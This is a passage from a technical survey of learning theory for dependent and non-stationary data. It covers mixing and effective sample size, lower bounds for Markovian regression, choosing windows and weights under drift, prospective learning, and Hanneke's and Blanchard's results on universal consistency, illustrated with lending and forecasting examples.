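The leading term has no mixing-time factor. V measures how noise accumulates. It is the largest variance that (1/√n) Σ W_i g(x_i) can have, where W_i is the difference between y_i and the best predictor's output, and g is the difference between any nearby predictor and the best one, scaled to a mean square of 1. If the noise has mean zero given everything that came before it, as in a correctly specified linear regression, V is the noise variance and the leading term is the same as in the independent case.

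Both temperature problems fit this formula. In the forecasting problem, the noise u_t is independent from minute to minute, so V is σ_u² and every reading counts as a full observation. In the mean-estimation problem, the predictors are constants and the noise is each reading's departure from the mean, which persists for hours. V is then σ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ), and the effective sample size is again 5,000. A series can change slowly without having persistent errors, and it is persistence in the errors that reduces the effective sample size.

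The burn-in can be large. In the linear case it grows with the square of the block length. For data that mix as quickly as the temperature series, with one parameter and δ = 0.05, the blocks must be about 1,000 readings long, and n must exceed at least four million times an unspecified constant. A million readings may therefore be too few for the theorem to apply, although the direct calculation for the autoregressive series suggests that this requirement is far stricter than necessary. Ziemann and colleagues acknowledge that the burn-in can be exponentially large for smooth functions of many inputs. *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, gave a similar result for linear regression, with variances computed over blocks and a burn-in.

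For other losses, the standard technique still treats each block as one observation. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) describes regression with squared loss as a special case in which researchers had removed the resulting reduction in sample size. It also works out the effective sample size under blocking when there are many separate series. If 1,000 patients each wear a monitor for 10,000 readings, and the blocks must be 100 readings long, the effective sample size is on the order of 100,000, which is far more than the number of patients but only a hundredth of the number of readings.

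### When no method can recover the loss

The mixing time τ of a Markov chain is the number of steps after which its distribution is close to the long-run one from any starting point. An upper bound that contains τ might reflect a loose proof rather than a real loss of information. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) settled when the loss is real for linear regression with d features that follow a Markov chain, by proving lower bounds that hold for every possible method.

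If the noise is independent of the features, the smallest achievable error is of order σ²d/n, where σ² is now the noise variance, the same as for independent data. If the noise may depend on the features, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than τσ²d/n. The proof constructs two chains that very probably produce identical data over n steps but have different best linear rules, so no method can reliably choose the right rule from the data. In this second case, keeping about one observation in every τ and discarding the rest is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

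The second case arises easily in practice. Suppose a utility predicts hourly electricity demand as a straight-line function of temperature, but demand rises in both cold and hot weather. During a week-long heatwave, the line will underpredict demand every hour, and the 168 errors will be nearly identical. With a curve of the right shape, the remaining errors might well be independent from hour to hour, and the week would then contribute 168 useful observations. A better model can thus increase the effective sample size without new data. Bresler and colleagues' bound describes the worst chain with a given mixing time. For less extreme chains, the V in Ziemann and colleagues' theorem falls between σ² and roughly τσ².

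Some burn-in is also unavoidable, because no method can learn what happens in a region before the chain has visited it. Bresler and colleagues found that, even without noise, the worst-case error cannot fall by a constant factor in fewer than about κτ steps, where κ is large if the features hardly vary in some direction.

The training algorithm can also waste information. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, adjusts the parameters a little after each example or small batch. With a constant step size, it can lose the full factor τ even when the noise is independent and a better method would lose nothing. If the noise depends on the features, it can settle permanently on slightly wrong parameters. For one kind of autoregressive data, Bresler and colleagues improved the error rate with experience replay, which stores past observations and trains on random draws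 from them. Their bounds then depended on the mixing time only through its square root.

### Results for neural networks

Several recent papers extend these guarantees to neural networks. In *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026) proved a bound for a broad class of nonlinear regressions, including single-layer networks. The analyst chooses the effective sample size in this bound. A larger value shrinks the terms for the complexity of the class but shortens the gaps between blocks, which increases the term for dependence. With a suitable value, the error falls at the classical rate, with the effective sample size in place of the actual one.

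Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) studied deep networks trained by gradient descent in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. Earlier theorems for dependent data assumed that training finds the network with the lowest empirical risk, which nobody can compute in practice. For exponentially mixing data and a target function of d inputs with smoothness p, they proved that the expected squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2p/(2p+d) + ε) for any ε > 0. Apart from ε, this is the best possible rate for i.i.d. data.

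The number of inputs affects this rate far more than dependence does. With p = 1 and ten inputs, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. If the inputs vary in only two dimensions, it takes about four times as much, because the smaller number then replaces d, as Kohler and colleagues showed. But the result gives only the rate at which the error shrinks as n grows, not the constant in front, which slow mixing can make large. It also requires the new case to be independent of the whole training series, which rules out predicting the next step. The networks are also unusual. They consist of many small networks side by side, and in this line of work training mainly adjusts how much each one contributes to the output.

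Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, compared a block bound with measured generalisation gaps. They trained networks to predict the next value of an autoregressive series from the last 32 values, with φ between 0.2 and 0.8, and tested each network on the last fifth of its series. The bounds were orders of magnitude larger than the measured gaps. For φ = 0.8 and 18,000 readings, the formula for the mean gives an effective sample size of 2,000, while the block argument leaves about 230 usable observations.

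Gahtan and Bronstein also compared series with the same effective size. At an effective size of 2,000, the average gap was 0.074 for φ = 0.2 and 0.018 for φ = 0.8, though the 12 runs behind each average varied widely. They concluded that stronger dependence can help when the amount of information is equal, perhaps because the networks exploit regularities in time. A simpler explanation, from the regression theory, is that the strongly dependent series had more readings. They used 18,000 readings for it and 3,000 for the other to match the effective sizes. In next-step prediction with fresh noise, every reading adds information, so six times the readings should make the gap about a sixth as large. The measured gap was about a quarter as large. Matching on the effective size for the mean therefore probably gave the strongly dependent series an advantage.

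### Data with no time order

Blocking relies on dependence fading over time, but people in a social network are not ordered along a timeline. For example, students in the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a large American survey, named up to ten friends each, and friends influence one another's behaviour. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2019) uses a condition that the mathematician Roland Dobrushin introduced in 1968 for models in statistical physics.

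The influence of student j on student i is the largest change in the probability of any event concerning i that can result from changing j's data while everyone else's stay fixed. The maximum is taken over all possible values of the fixed data. Dobrushin's condition is α < 1, where α is the largest total influence that any student receives from all the others. Under this condition, any two students can still depend on each other, however far apart they are in the network.

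For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the condition implies

P( |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−(1−α)nε²/2).

Dependence in effect multiplies the sample size by 1 − α. If ten friends each have an influence of 0.05, α is 0.5 and half the sample size remains. If each has an influence of 0.09, only a tenth remains. At 0.11 the condition fails, and the effective sample size may be zero, because some distributions with α barely above 1 are extremely dependent. Dagan and colleagues proved that if α is below 1 and each example on its own has the same distribution, a class of VC dimension d is learnable to within ε of its best predictor from about d/ε² examples. This matches the i.i.d. figure up to logarithmic factors. Under a stricter version of the condition, the generalisation gap for the whole class is also within a constant factor of its i.i.d. value.

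The condition is demanding because the definition takes the worst case over everyone else's data. If a friend's choice completely decides a student's own in even one rare situation, the friend's influence is 1 and the condition fails. A researcher who has observed one network once will find it hard to rule out such situations.

### Where the mixing rate comes from

Time series pose a similar difficulty because the block bound requires a value for β(a). In the notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, last updated 2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks that an early method of this kind required a mixing rate "which we don't really know how to estimate". Shalizi later added a reference to estimators developed with Daniel McDonald and Mark Schervish. The three presented the block bound for autoregressive models in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive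 models* (2011).

Shalizi's notebook cites a 2010 theorem by Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel showing that ergodicity alone is enough for empirical risk to converge for all the predictors in a class of finite VC dimension at once. Like the result for a single predictor, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Estimating the rate, on the other hand, relies on the same data whose information content is in doubt. In the two-state economy above, a calm spell lasts 50 months on average and a recession 12.5, so 144 months contain only about two full cycles. Two recessions are too few for the lender to tell whether the monthly probability of a recession continuing is 0.92 or 0.96. If it is 0.96, the effective sample size falls from about eight months to between four and five. If the economy also has a cycle longer than the record, the part that the data cover will look like a trend. The lender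 cannot distinguish a slowly mixing stationary process from a drifting one using the record alone.

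## How much past data should be used when the distribution drifts?

If a series is stationary, a longer record improves the estimate, even when slow mixing means that each extra month adds little information. If the distribution drifts, adding old records to an average can make it less accurate. A lender whose default rate is drifting therefore has to decide how far back to look. Including older loans makes the estimate less noisy but also pulls it toward the default rate of past borrowers, who differ from current applicants.

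### The cube-root law

Suppose that observations are independent, that one arrives at each step, and that no predictor's risk changes by more than Δ per step. The lender estimates a predictor's current risk by averaging its losses on the last r observations. The sampling error of this average is of order 1/√r. The risk k steps ago may differ from the current risk by up to kΔ, so the drift error is at most rΔ. The table shows the sum of these two terms for Δ = 0.00001.

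| Window r | Sampling error 1/√r | Drift error, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1,360 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 1.000 | more than 1 |

Setting the derivative of 1/√r + rΔ to zero gives a best window of r = (2Δ)^(−2/3), about 1,360, and an error of about 1.9 × Δ^(1/3), or 0.04. Neither formula includes the total number of records, so the error stays at 0.04 even if the lender has millions of older ones. The error grows with the cube root of the drift, so the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error.

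If a lender makes eight times as many loans a month while the economy changes at the same rate, the drift per loan falls to an eighth and the error halves. With i.i.d. data, four times as many loans would be enough to halve the error, and old loans would be as useful as new ones.

Rahman and Tabassum's loan file grew by about 9,400 loans a month. If the risk of a scorecard drifted by five percentage points a year, the best window would be about 10,800 loans, or five weeks of lending, and the error would be about 1.4 percentage points. This calculation treats the loans as independent, but loans made in the same month are subject to the same economic conditions, which raises the sampling error and makes the best window longer.

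For a class of VC dimension d, the sampling error is of order √(d/r), so the best window is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and gives an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3). Rakesh Barve and Philip Long proved in 1996 that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if Δ is the only restriction on the drift.

Using the formula requires knowing Δ. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) reports that most methods for detecting drift avoid this problem by having the user tune the window size.

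### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

Drift is hard to measure when each step supplies a single observation. A loan that defaults today could have had a default probability of 5% or 95%. To measure how far today's distribution is from the one a thousand steps ago, a lender would need many observations from each, but it has only one from each. If observations arrived in large batches, such as thousands of independent loans under the same conditions, the lender could compare the batches directly.

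In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) present an algorithm that chooses the window without estimating the drift. It uses S(r), an upper limit on the sampling error for a window of r observations, derived from the theory of independent data.

1. Start with r = 1.
2. For every predictor in the class, compare its average loss on the last r observations with its average loss on the last 2r. Take the largest difference.
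3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), chance could explain it. Double r and return to step 2, unless the record is too short.
4. Otherwise, stop and train on the last r observations.

Suppose a scorecard has erred on 10% of the last 10,000 loans and on 40% of earlier ones, and let S(r) be 1/√r. At r = 8,192, the average loss is about 10% over the last 8,192 loans and 22% over the last 16,384. The difference of 0.12 exceeds the threshold of 0.044, so the algorithm stops at 8,192. If the earlier error rate had been 12%, the differences would normally have stayed below the threshold and the algorithm would have kept doubling the window, which would have introduced a bias of up to two percentage points.

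The proof uses two facts. When the difference is small, doubling the window does not worsen the algorithm's upper bound on the error. When it is large, at least one of the last 2r distributions differs from the current one by more than S(r), so the drift term in the bound for any longer window is already comparable to the sampling error at r. The chosen window's error is therefore within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with r. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

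The proof multiplies the sampling error by a constant of 21. For the best window in the table, this gives an error margin of 21 × 0.027 = 0.57, which is too large to be useful. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the error scales than about its size.

An adaptive window can be much better than one calculated from Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the distribution moves back and forth by Δ at every step, so it is never more than Δ from its current position. When Δ is 0.00001, the cube-root formula would still give a window of only about 1,360 observations. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole record, and its error is of order Δ + √(d/n), apart from the slowly growing term. If there is no drift, it nearly achieves the i.i.d. rate.

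For classifiers, step 2 reduces to ordinary training, even when the class is infinite. The algorithm flips the labels of the newer r observations, leaves the older r unchanged, and finds the classifier with the lowest error on all 2r. If the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the largest difference equals one half minus that error. With enough observations, a classifier can do much better than chance on this altered data only if the joint distribution of x and y has changed. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard for many classes. Approximating the difference within a factor α weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to about α².

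The algorithm also requires S(r) to be known in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for estimating how often each of many items occurs. For example, an online shop may want to estimate each product's current share of sales as products come and go. The worst-case sampling error depends on the number of products, which may be unknown or unlimited. Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the sampling error from the sales data, so it can use a shorter window when a few products account for most purchases.

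### When data are both dependent and drifting

All of this assumes independent observations. A guarantee by Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, requires neither independence nor stationarity, nor even mixing. It concerns the expected loss on the next case given everything observed so far. The learner gives each past observation t a weight q_t, with the weights usually adding up to 1. The discrepancy of these weights is

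disc(q) = sup_h ( E[loss of h at time n + 1, given the past] − Σ q_t E[loss of h at time t, given what came before t] ).

In words, it is the most by which the expected loss of any predictor on the next case can exceed its weighted expected loss in the past. For i.i.d. data it is zero. For a class of M predictors with losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

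expected loss on the next case ≤ weighted past loss + disc(q) + ‖q‖ √( 2 ln(M/δ) ),

where ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights on n observations, ‖q‖ is 1/√n. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.045, only about twice the 0.023 of the i.i.d. bound. For infinite classes, a measure of how many different patterns of losses the class can produce along the possible histories replaces M.

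Dependence seems to barely weaken the bound because the proof compares each loss with its expectation given the past. This difference has mean zero whatever the past, so the proof can still multiply the exponential moments one step at a time, without the independence that the i.i.d. proof uses. The discrepancy captures every way the next case differs from the past, and it does not have to shrink as n grows.

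Good weights sometimes favor older data. Kuznetsov and Mohri describe a random walk around a ring, in which the probability of stepping left depends on the current position. Weighting all past steps equally generally gives a positive discrepancy, but weighting only those that started from the current position reduces it to zero. If the ring has 100 positions, all visited equally often, a million steps provide 10,000 useful ones, some of them very old. Similarly, a lender in the first month of a recession can learn more about next month from the months that followed earlier recession months than from the calm months just past.

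The learner cannot calculate the discrepancy without a further assumption, because the next case has not been observed. In an earlier paper, *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-stationary Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the last s observations come, on average, from distributions close to that of the next one. The learner can then estimate part of the discrepancy by comparing the weighted history with those s observations. The other part, the difference between the distributions of the last s observations and that of the next one, enters the bound as an unknown. They cite Barve and Long's lower bound to argue that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

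Estimating the discrepancy adds ‖q − p‖ to ‖q‖ in the bound, where p gives each of the last s observations a weight of 1/s. The resulting bound is tightest when q = p, which means the learner discards all older data. This is because ‖q‖ + ‖q − p‖ is at least ‖p‖ by the triangle inequality, and any predictor's weighted past loss plus the estimated discrepancy is at least its average loss on the last s observations. With s = 1,000 and 1,000 predictors, the sampling term is then about 0.15. The learner still has to choose s, which is the same problem as choosing a window length.

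Old data can still improve forecasts in practice. One of Kuznetsov and Mohri's algorithms chooses weights to make the history resemble the recent data, with a penalty for departing from equal weights, and then fits a weighted regression. The theorem does not specify the strength of the penalty, so it is set by cross-validation.

### Weighting old data instead of discarding it

A window of length r gives the r most recent observations a weight of 1/r each and older ones a weight of zero. Forecasters often prefer weights that fade gradually with age. The effective sample size for a vector of weights q is 1/‖q‖². If the weights halve every 1,000 observations, it is about 2,900, no matter how long the record is.

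*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) splits the excess risk of a weighted learner into a learning error and a drift error. The learning error comes from limited data. The drift error is the squared distance between the best predictor for the weighted past and the best predictor for the next case. It depends on the weights and on how the distributions change, but not on the hypothesis class or the dependence between observations.

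For squared loss and a model with a fixed number of parameters, they proved that the learning error falls in inverse proportion to the effective sample size, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even when dependence fades only algebraically, as long as predictors that are close on average cannot differ greatly on rare inputs. If β(k) falls like 1/k², comparable earlier results gave a rate of n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error with a million observations is 0.0001 at that rate and 0.000001 at the new one. The guarantee also covers every set of weights in a chosen family at once, so a forecaster may choose the weights by testing them on past data.

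Drift still limits accuracy despite the faster rate. Suppose the best predictor moves by up to κ per step, in the units of the predicted quantity. A window of r observations then gives an excess squared error of order 1/r + κ²r² for one parameter. The best window is again of order κ^(−2/3), which gives an excess squared error of order κ^(2/3). The typical distance from the best predictor is therefore of order κ^(1/3), consistent with the cube-root law.

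Sudden breaks lead to a different trade-off. Suppose a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 jumped to a new mean 100 observations ago, and a forecaster averages the last s observations. The expected squared error is

1/s + J²(1 − 100/s)² for s of at least 100,

where J is the size of the jump and 1 − 100/s is the share of the window from before it. The best window depends strongly on J.

| Size of jump | Best window | Error compared with using only the 100 observations since the jump |
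|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 1% lower |
| 0.1 | 200 | 25% lower |
| Below 0.07 | The whole record | At least 50% lower, if the record is long |

Brock and Nagler derived the same pattern for linear models, step functions and neural networks. After a large break, the error depends on the number of observations since the break and hardly on the length of the series. Including a few older observations does little harm, because their contribution to the drift error grows with the square of their share of the data. The forecaster does better to ignore a small break.

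### Shifts that do not accumulate

The cube-root law allows for drift in which each step moves the distribution further in the same direction, but in many series the changes partly cancel out. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RIDER based on this partial cancellation. RIDER is meant for the shifts that remain after the analyst has accounted for trends, seasons and known breaks.

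Their model starts from a fixed parent distribution and divides the possible cases into many small cells. In each period, a random factor with an average of 1 raises or lowers the probability of each cell. The factors are independent across cells, but each one follows a stationary series over time. If W_t is the factor in period t and β_k the weight on the data from k periods ago, the expected excess risk is proportional to

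E[ (W_(T+1) − Σ β_k W_(T+1−k))² ] + Σ β_k² c_k.

The squared term measures how well the weighted past reproduces the next period's distribution. The remaining sum is the sampling error, where c_k is larger for periods with fewer observations.

Several common ways of weighting past data are optimal in special cases. If sampling error dominates, pooling all the data is best. If sampling error is negligible and the factors follow a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient φ, the latest period gets a weight of φ, and the remaining 1 − φ is spread evenly over the whole history. With φ = 0.7, 30% of the weight goes to the full record, however much data the latest period contains. Old data stay useful because the distribution keeps reverting towards its parent distribution. A slightly more complex time-series model adds weights that decay exponentially with age.

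RIDER can estimate the weights without modelling the shifts in detail. In the model, a shift disturbs the average of every function of the data by the same factor, relative to that function's ordinary variance. The analyst can therefore choose some simple functions, such as the features themselves, and find the weights that make their past averages best predict the next ones. RIDER outperformed standard weighting schemes in predicting stock-market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides. It also improved several existing methods when used for fine-tuning on Yearbook, a set of dated portrait photographs.

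Jeong and colleagues call the independence of the factors a strong assumption. A recession violates it by making defaults more common among many kinds of borrower at once. An analyst using RIDER would need to model the recession separately.

### Regimes that arrive at uncertain times

Recessions are easier to describe as a regime that comes and goes. For an economy that switches between calm and crisis, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* gives an exact formula for the error that this causes. Let π be the share of crisis data in the training set, p the probability that the next period is a crisis, and R₀ and R₁ a predictor's risks in calm and crisis. Then

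risk in the next period − risk on the training mixture = (p − π)(R₁ − R₀).

In the earlier two-state economy, the probability of a recession next month is 0.02 after a calm month and 0.92 after a recession month, so a fifth of months are in recession in the long run. A scorecard that errs on 10% of loans in calm months and 30% in recessions has a long-run average risk of 14%. This average overstates next month's risk if the economy is calm now (10.4%) and understates it if the economy is in recession (28.4%).

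A learner that has seen only calm periods cannot distinguish between two worlds whose calm periods are identical but whose crises differ. The paper proves that every method therefore has an unavoidable excess risk in at least one of the two worlds. This risk is proportional to the probability of a crisis multiplied by a measure of how much the regimes differ with respect to the hypothesis class, and it does not shrink with the sample size.

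The paper also tested its penalty for regime mismatch on 25 years of global equity indices. When calculated with the share of crisis periods that actually followed, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training and later performance. Some correlation was to be expected, since the formula is exact and the calculation used future information. The penalty had no significant correlation with the gap when it was estimated from training data alone, which showed what a crisis looks like but not when the next one would start.

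### Change that follows a pattern

When the distribution changes predictably, neither a window nor fading weights make good use of past data. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. About half the labels in any long window are 1. Ordinary risk minimisation fits a single rule to all steps, so it can do no better than guessing, with an error rate of 50%. A learner that also takes the time step as an input can predict 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps, which lowers the error rate to 20%.

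De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general theory in *Prospective Learning*. A prospective learner chooses a predictor for each future step, which is equivalent to choosing a single predictor that takes time as an input. Its prospective risk is its expected long-run average future loss, given the data so far. The benchmark is the lowest prospective risk any learner could achieve with the same data.

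Their theorem applies to a finite family of random processes and has two conditions. First, the learner must use a growing series of hypothesis classes whose best members approach the benchmark. Second, the average loss on past data must approach the long-run future loss for all the sequences in the class at once. If both conditions hold and the learner minimises past loss over a class that grows slowly enough, then after enough steps its prospective risk is very probably within any chosen margin of the benchmark.

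The slow growth is essential because the class of all possible sequences contains one that reproduces every past label but gives no information about the next. A learner free to choose from that class would memorise the label for each date. A one-off break does not violate the condition on past losses, because the steps before it make up a shrinking share of the average. The break can still delay learning, and the theorem does not bound the delay.

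Meeting the benchmark does not always mean predicting well. If a two-state Markov chain changes state with probability 0.9 at each step, the next state is easy to predict, but predictions for the distant future are no better than guesses, so the lowest possible long-run error is 50%. De Silva and colleagues calculate that this error falls to about 36% if each step into the future counts 10% less than the one before.

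To apply the method, the experiments used a neural network that received the time as sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. In one test, the label was the sign of a number for 20 steps, then the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. The network's risk approached zero, while methods that produced one rule for all future steps did far worse. Results were similar for classifying handwritten digits or small photographs when the meaning of the labels changed every ten steps. For the photographs, though, attaching the time to the image instead of to a late layer of the network raised the error rate by almost 20 percentage points.

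These tests suited the method because the sign task repeats every 40 steps, and a sufficiently long set of the waves includes one with exactly that period. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, a follow-up by Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), tested inputs and a class boundary that moved steadily in one direction. The waves worked less well there than powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on), but the powers failed on the alternating task. The learner therefore has to start with a description of time that suits the kind of change, and the theorem does not supply one.

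The follow-up also found that the method still worked when observations were missing or several arrived at once. When the network could use each observation only once, it needed about 2,500 observations instead of 250. Decision trees that took time as an input learned faster than the network.

Later that year, *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to learners whose actions affect what happens next. The paper tested a prospective learner in a simulation of foraging on a track with seven positions, where food appeared alternately in two places and then decayed. The learner approached the best strategy orders of magnitude faster than standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. The theorem guarantees convergence to the best strategy only in the limit of unlimited data, and how fast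 such a learner must improve with finite data remains an open problem.

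## For which data sequences is learning possible at all?

Every guarantee so far rests on some restriction, such as independence, mixing, slow drift or a known pattern of change. Some restriction is unavoidable, because there are sequences on which every method fails. Suppose a lender numbers its loan applications 1, 2, 3 and so on, and records nothing else about them. A fixed but unknown function of the number determines whether each loan defaults. If that function was chosen by tossing a coin for each number, the outcomes of the first million loans carry no information about the next one. Every method is then wrong half the time on average over the possible functions, so each method has an expected error rate of at least one half on at least one function.

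This failure occurs because application numbers eventually grow past any fixed range, not merely because each number is new. Incomes drawn independently from a continuous distribution also never repeat exactly, but they keep falling in ranges that earlier incomes have covered. Any yes-or-no function of income agrees, outside a set of small probability, with one that switches only finitely often, and a learner can find the switches. Dates also grow past any fixed range, so a learner that takes time as an input needs some restriction on how the answer may depend on time.

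### Universal consistency

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) set out to identify exactly which sequences allow learning. The inputs X₁, X₂, … may follow any random process, and each label is f*(X_t), where f* is a fixed, unknown target function. A learning rule is universally consistent for a process if, for every target function, its long-run average loss tends to zero with probability one. The rule may depend on the process but not on the target function.

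Hanneke distinguished three settings by what the learner sees after each prediction:

- In inductive learning, the learner trains on n labelled examples, fixes a predictor and never changes it.
- In self-adaptive learning, the learner also sees the later inputs, without their labels, and may revise its predictor.
- In online learning, the learner sees the true label after every prediction.

A lender that builds one scorecard and keeps it is an inductive learner. If it adjusts the scorecard as its applicants change, without waiting for their outcomes, it is self-adaptive. Online learning would require it to know how each loan turned out before deciding on the next. In the inductive and self-adaptive settings, the long-run loss after training has to approach zero as n grows. For i.i.d. inputs, the long-run loss of an inductive predictor is its risk.

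### The condition for inductive and self-adaptive learning

For a set A of possible inputs, let μ̂(A) be the long-run share of the data that falls in A:

μ̂(A) = lim sup (1/n) × (number of X₁, …, X_n that lie in A), as n → ∞.

The limit superior covers shares that never settle, by taking the highest level to which they keep returning. Hanneke's condition concerns sets that shrink to nothing, meaning that A₁ contains A₂, A₂ contains A₃ and so on, and no input belongs to all of them. For every such series of sets,

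E[ μ̂(A_k) ] → 0 as k → ∞.

In words, as the sets shrink to nothing, the expected long-run share of data in them must shrink to zero too.

The condition holds for i.i.d. data because the law of large numbers makes μ̂(A) equal to the probability of A, and the probabilities of sets that shrink to the empty set tend to zero. It fails for the application numbers. Let A_k contain all numbers from k upwards. These sets shrink to the empty set because no number belongs to all of them, but every application after the first k − 1 falls in A_k, so the long-run share of applications in A_k is 1 for every k.

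All stationary processes satisfy the condition, whether or not their dependence fades over time. So do some processes in which the share of each input never converges. Hanneke describes a sequence that alternates between two inputs in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The share of the first input keeps moving between less than a third and more than two thirds, so a predictor's average loss may never converge. Learning is still trivial, because a learner that has seen both inputs knows both labels. Every process satisfies the condition if there are only finitely many possible inputs.

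The proof that the condition is necessary extends the coin-toss example. If the condition fails, the input space can be divided into countably many cells so that, with positive probability, the cells missed in training still contain a substantial share of the later data, however long training lasts. All inputs in a cell get the same label, chosen by a coin toss. The learner can only guess in the cells it missed, so it gets about half of that share wrong. Seeing the later inputs does not help, because they carry no information about the coin tosses.

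Conversely, if the condition holds, there is a growing sequence of finite sets of predictors whose best members come arbitrarily close to any target in long-run average loss. Hanneke used such a sequence to build an inductive rule, so inductive and self-adaptive learning are possible for exactly the same processes.

### The condition for online learning

An online learner can recover from entering a new region, because it soon sees a label there. What matters is how often it enters one. The online condition is that, for every division of the input space into countably many cells,

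number of cells visited in the first T steps = o(T), with probability one.

Here o(T) means that the number of distinct cells visited, divided by T, tends to zero. This condition is necessary by the same coin-toss argument as before. If each cell's label is set by a coin toss, the learner can only guess the first time the data reach a cell, and about half of those guesses are wrong. The error rate therefore cannot tend to zero unless the share of steps that are first visits does.

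A sequence that moves to a new input at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and repeats each one until the next move, visits 20 inputs in a million steps. An online learner that memorises labels therefore makes at most 20 errors. A predictor fixed after training has to guess on every later input, and these inputs eventually make up almost all of the data.

| Sequence of inputs | Inductive or self-adaptive learning possible? | Online learning possible? |
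|---|---|---|
| Any stationary process, including i.i.d. data | Yes | Yes |
| Two inputs, alternating in ever longer blocks | Yes | Yes |
| A new input at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, repeated in between | No | Yes |
| A new number at every step | No | No |

The third row depends on exact repetition. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, proved that a process that almost never produces exactly the same input twice satisfies either both conditions or neither. Loan applications with many detailed features hardly ever repeat. For such data, seeing every outcome promptly may make learning much faster, but it does not make an unlearnable sequence learnable.

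### One rule for every learnable sequence

A rule tailored to one process is of limited use to someone who does not know which process generates their data. Hanneke therefore asked whether a single rule could be universally consistent for every process that has a universally consistent rule. Such a rule is called optimistically universal, because its user assumes only that learning is possible.

In the self-adaptive setting, such a rule exists. Hanneke's construction works as follows.

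1. Fix a growing series of finite sets of candidate predictors, rich enough to approximate any target on any learnable sequence.
2. For each pair of candidates, track the share of inputs on which they disagree. This requires no labels.
3. Use the largest set in which, for every pair, the peak of this running share has risen only slightly since training ended. The analyst chooses the tolerance in advance and makes it stricter for larger sets.
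4. From that set, choose the candidate whose running average loss on the labelled data had the lowest peak.

Later inputs can only make the chosen set smaller, so the choice eventually stops changing. After that, a candidate that predicted future data badly would have to disagree often with a good one. The two would already have disagreed often enough in training for the learner to identify the bad one from the labels.

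An inductive learner must choose the size of the set without seeing the later inputs, and the right size depends on the process. Hanneke proved that no inductive rule is optimistically universal when the inputs can take uncountably many values, as real-valued inputs can. This holds even if all long-run shares converge.

For online learning, Hanneke solved the case of countably many inputs, where memorising is enough. He later offered $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal rule exists for real-valued inputs, and another $1,000 for settling whether the online condition is sufficient. Blanchard (2022) showed in *Universal Online Learning* that the answer to both questions is yes.

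The nearest-neighbour rule was a natural candidate. It predicts the label of the most similar past input and is universally consistent for i.i.d. inputs without label noise. But Blanchard built a learnable sequence on which its error rate tends to 100%. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is 1 for fractions whose denominator is a power of two and 0 for all other numbers. Such a fraction is chosen at random, followed by a run of other numbers that approach it, each a quarter as far away as the last. The fraction remains the nearest neighbour throughout, so the rule wrongly predicts 1 for every number in the run. The runs slowly get longer, so these fractions become a vanishing share of the data, and always predicting 0 would give an error rate tending to zero. A majority vote among the k nearest neighbours also fails, even if k grows with the number of observations n, provided it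 grows more slowly than n/(log n)^(1+δ) for some δ > 0.

The failure arises because one misleading point can be the nearest neighbour any number of times. Blanchard's rule deletes a stored point once it has been used twice, but keeps its label in case exactly the same point appears again. In the example, this rule makes about three errors per run, one on the fraction and two on the numbers after it. Because the runs keep getting longer, its error rate tends to zero. Blanchard proved that the rule is optimistically universal for any bounded loss.

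These results assume that the input determines the label exactly. According to Blanchard and colleagues, later work extended them to noisy and even adversarial labels, under mild conditions on the possible labels and without reducing the set of learnable processes. With such labels, zero loss is usually impossible, so the goal is to do as well in the long run as any fixed function.

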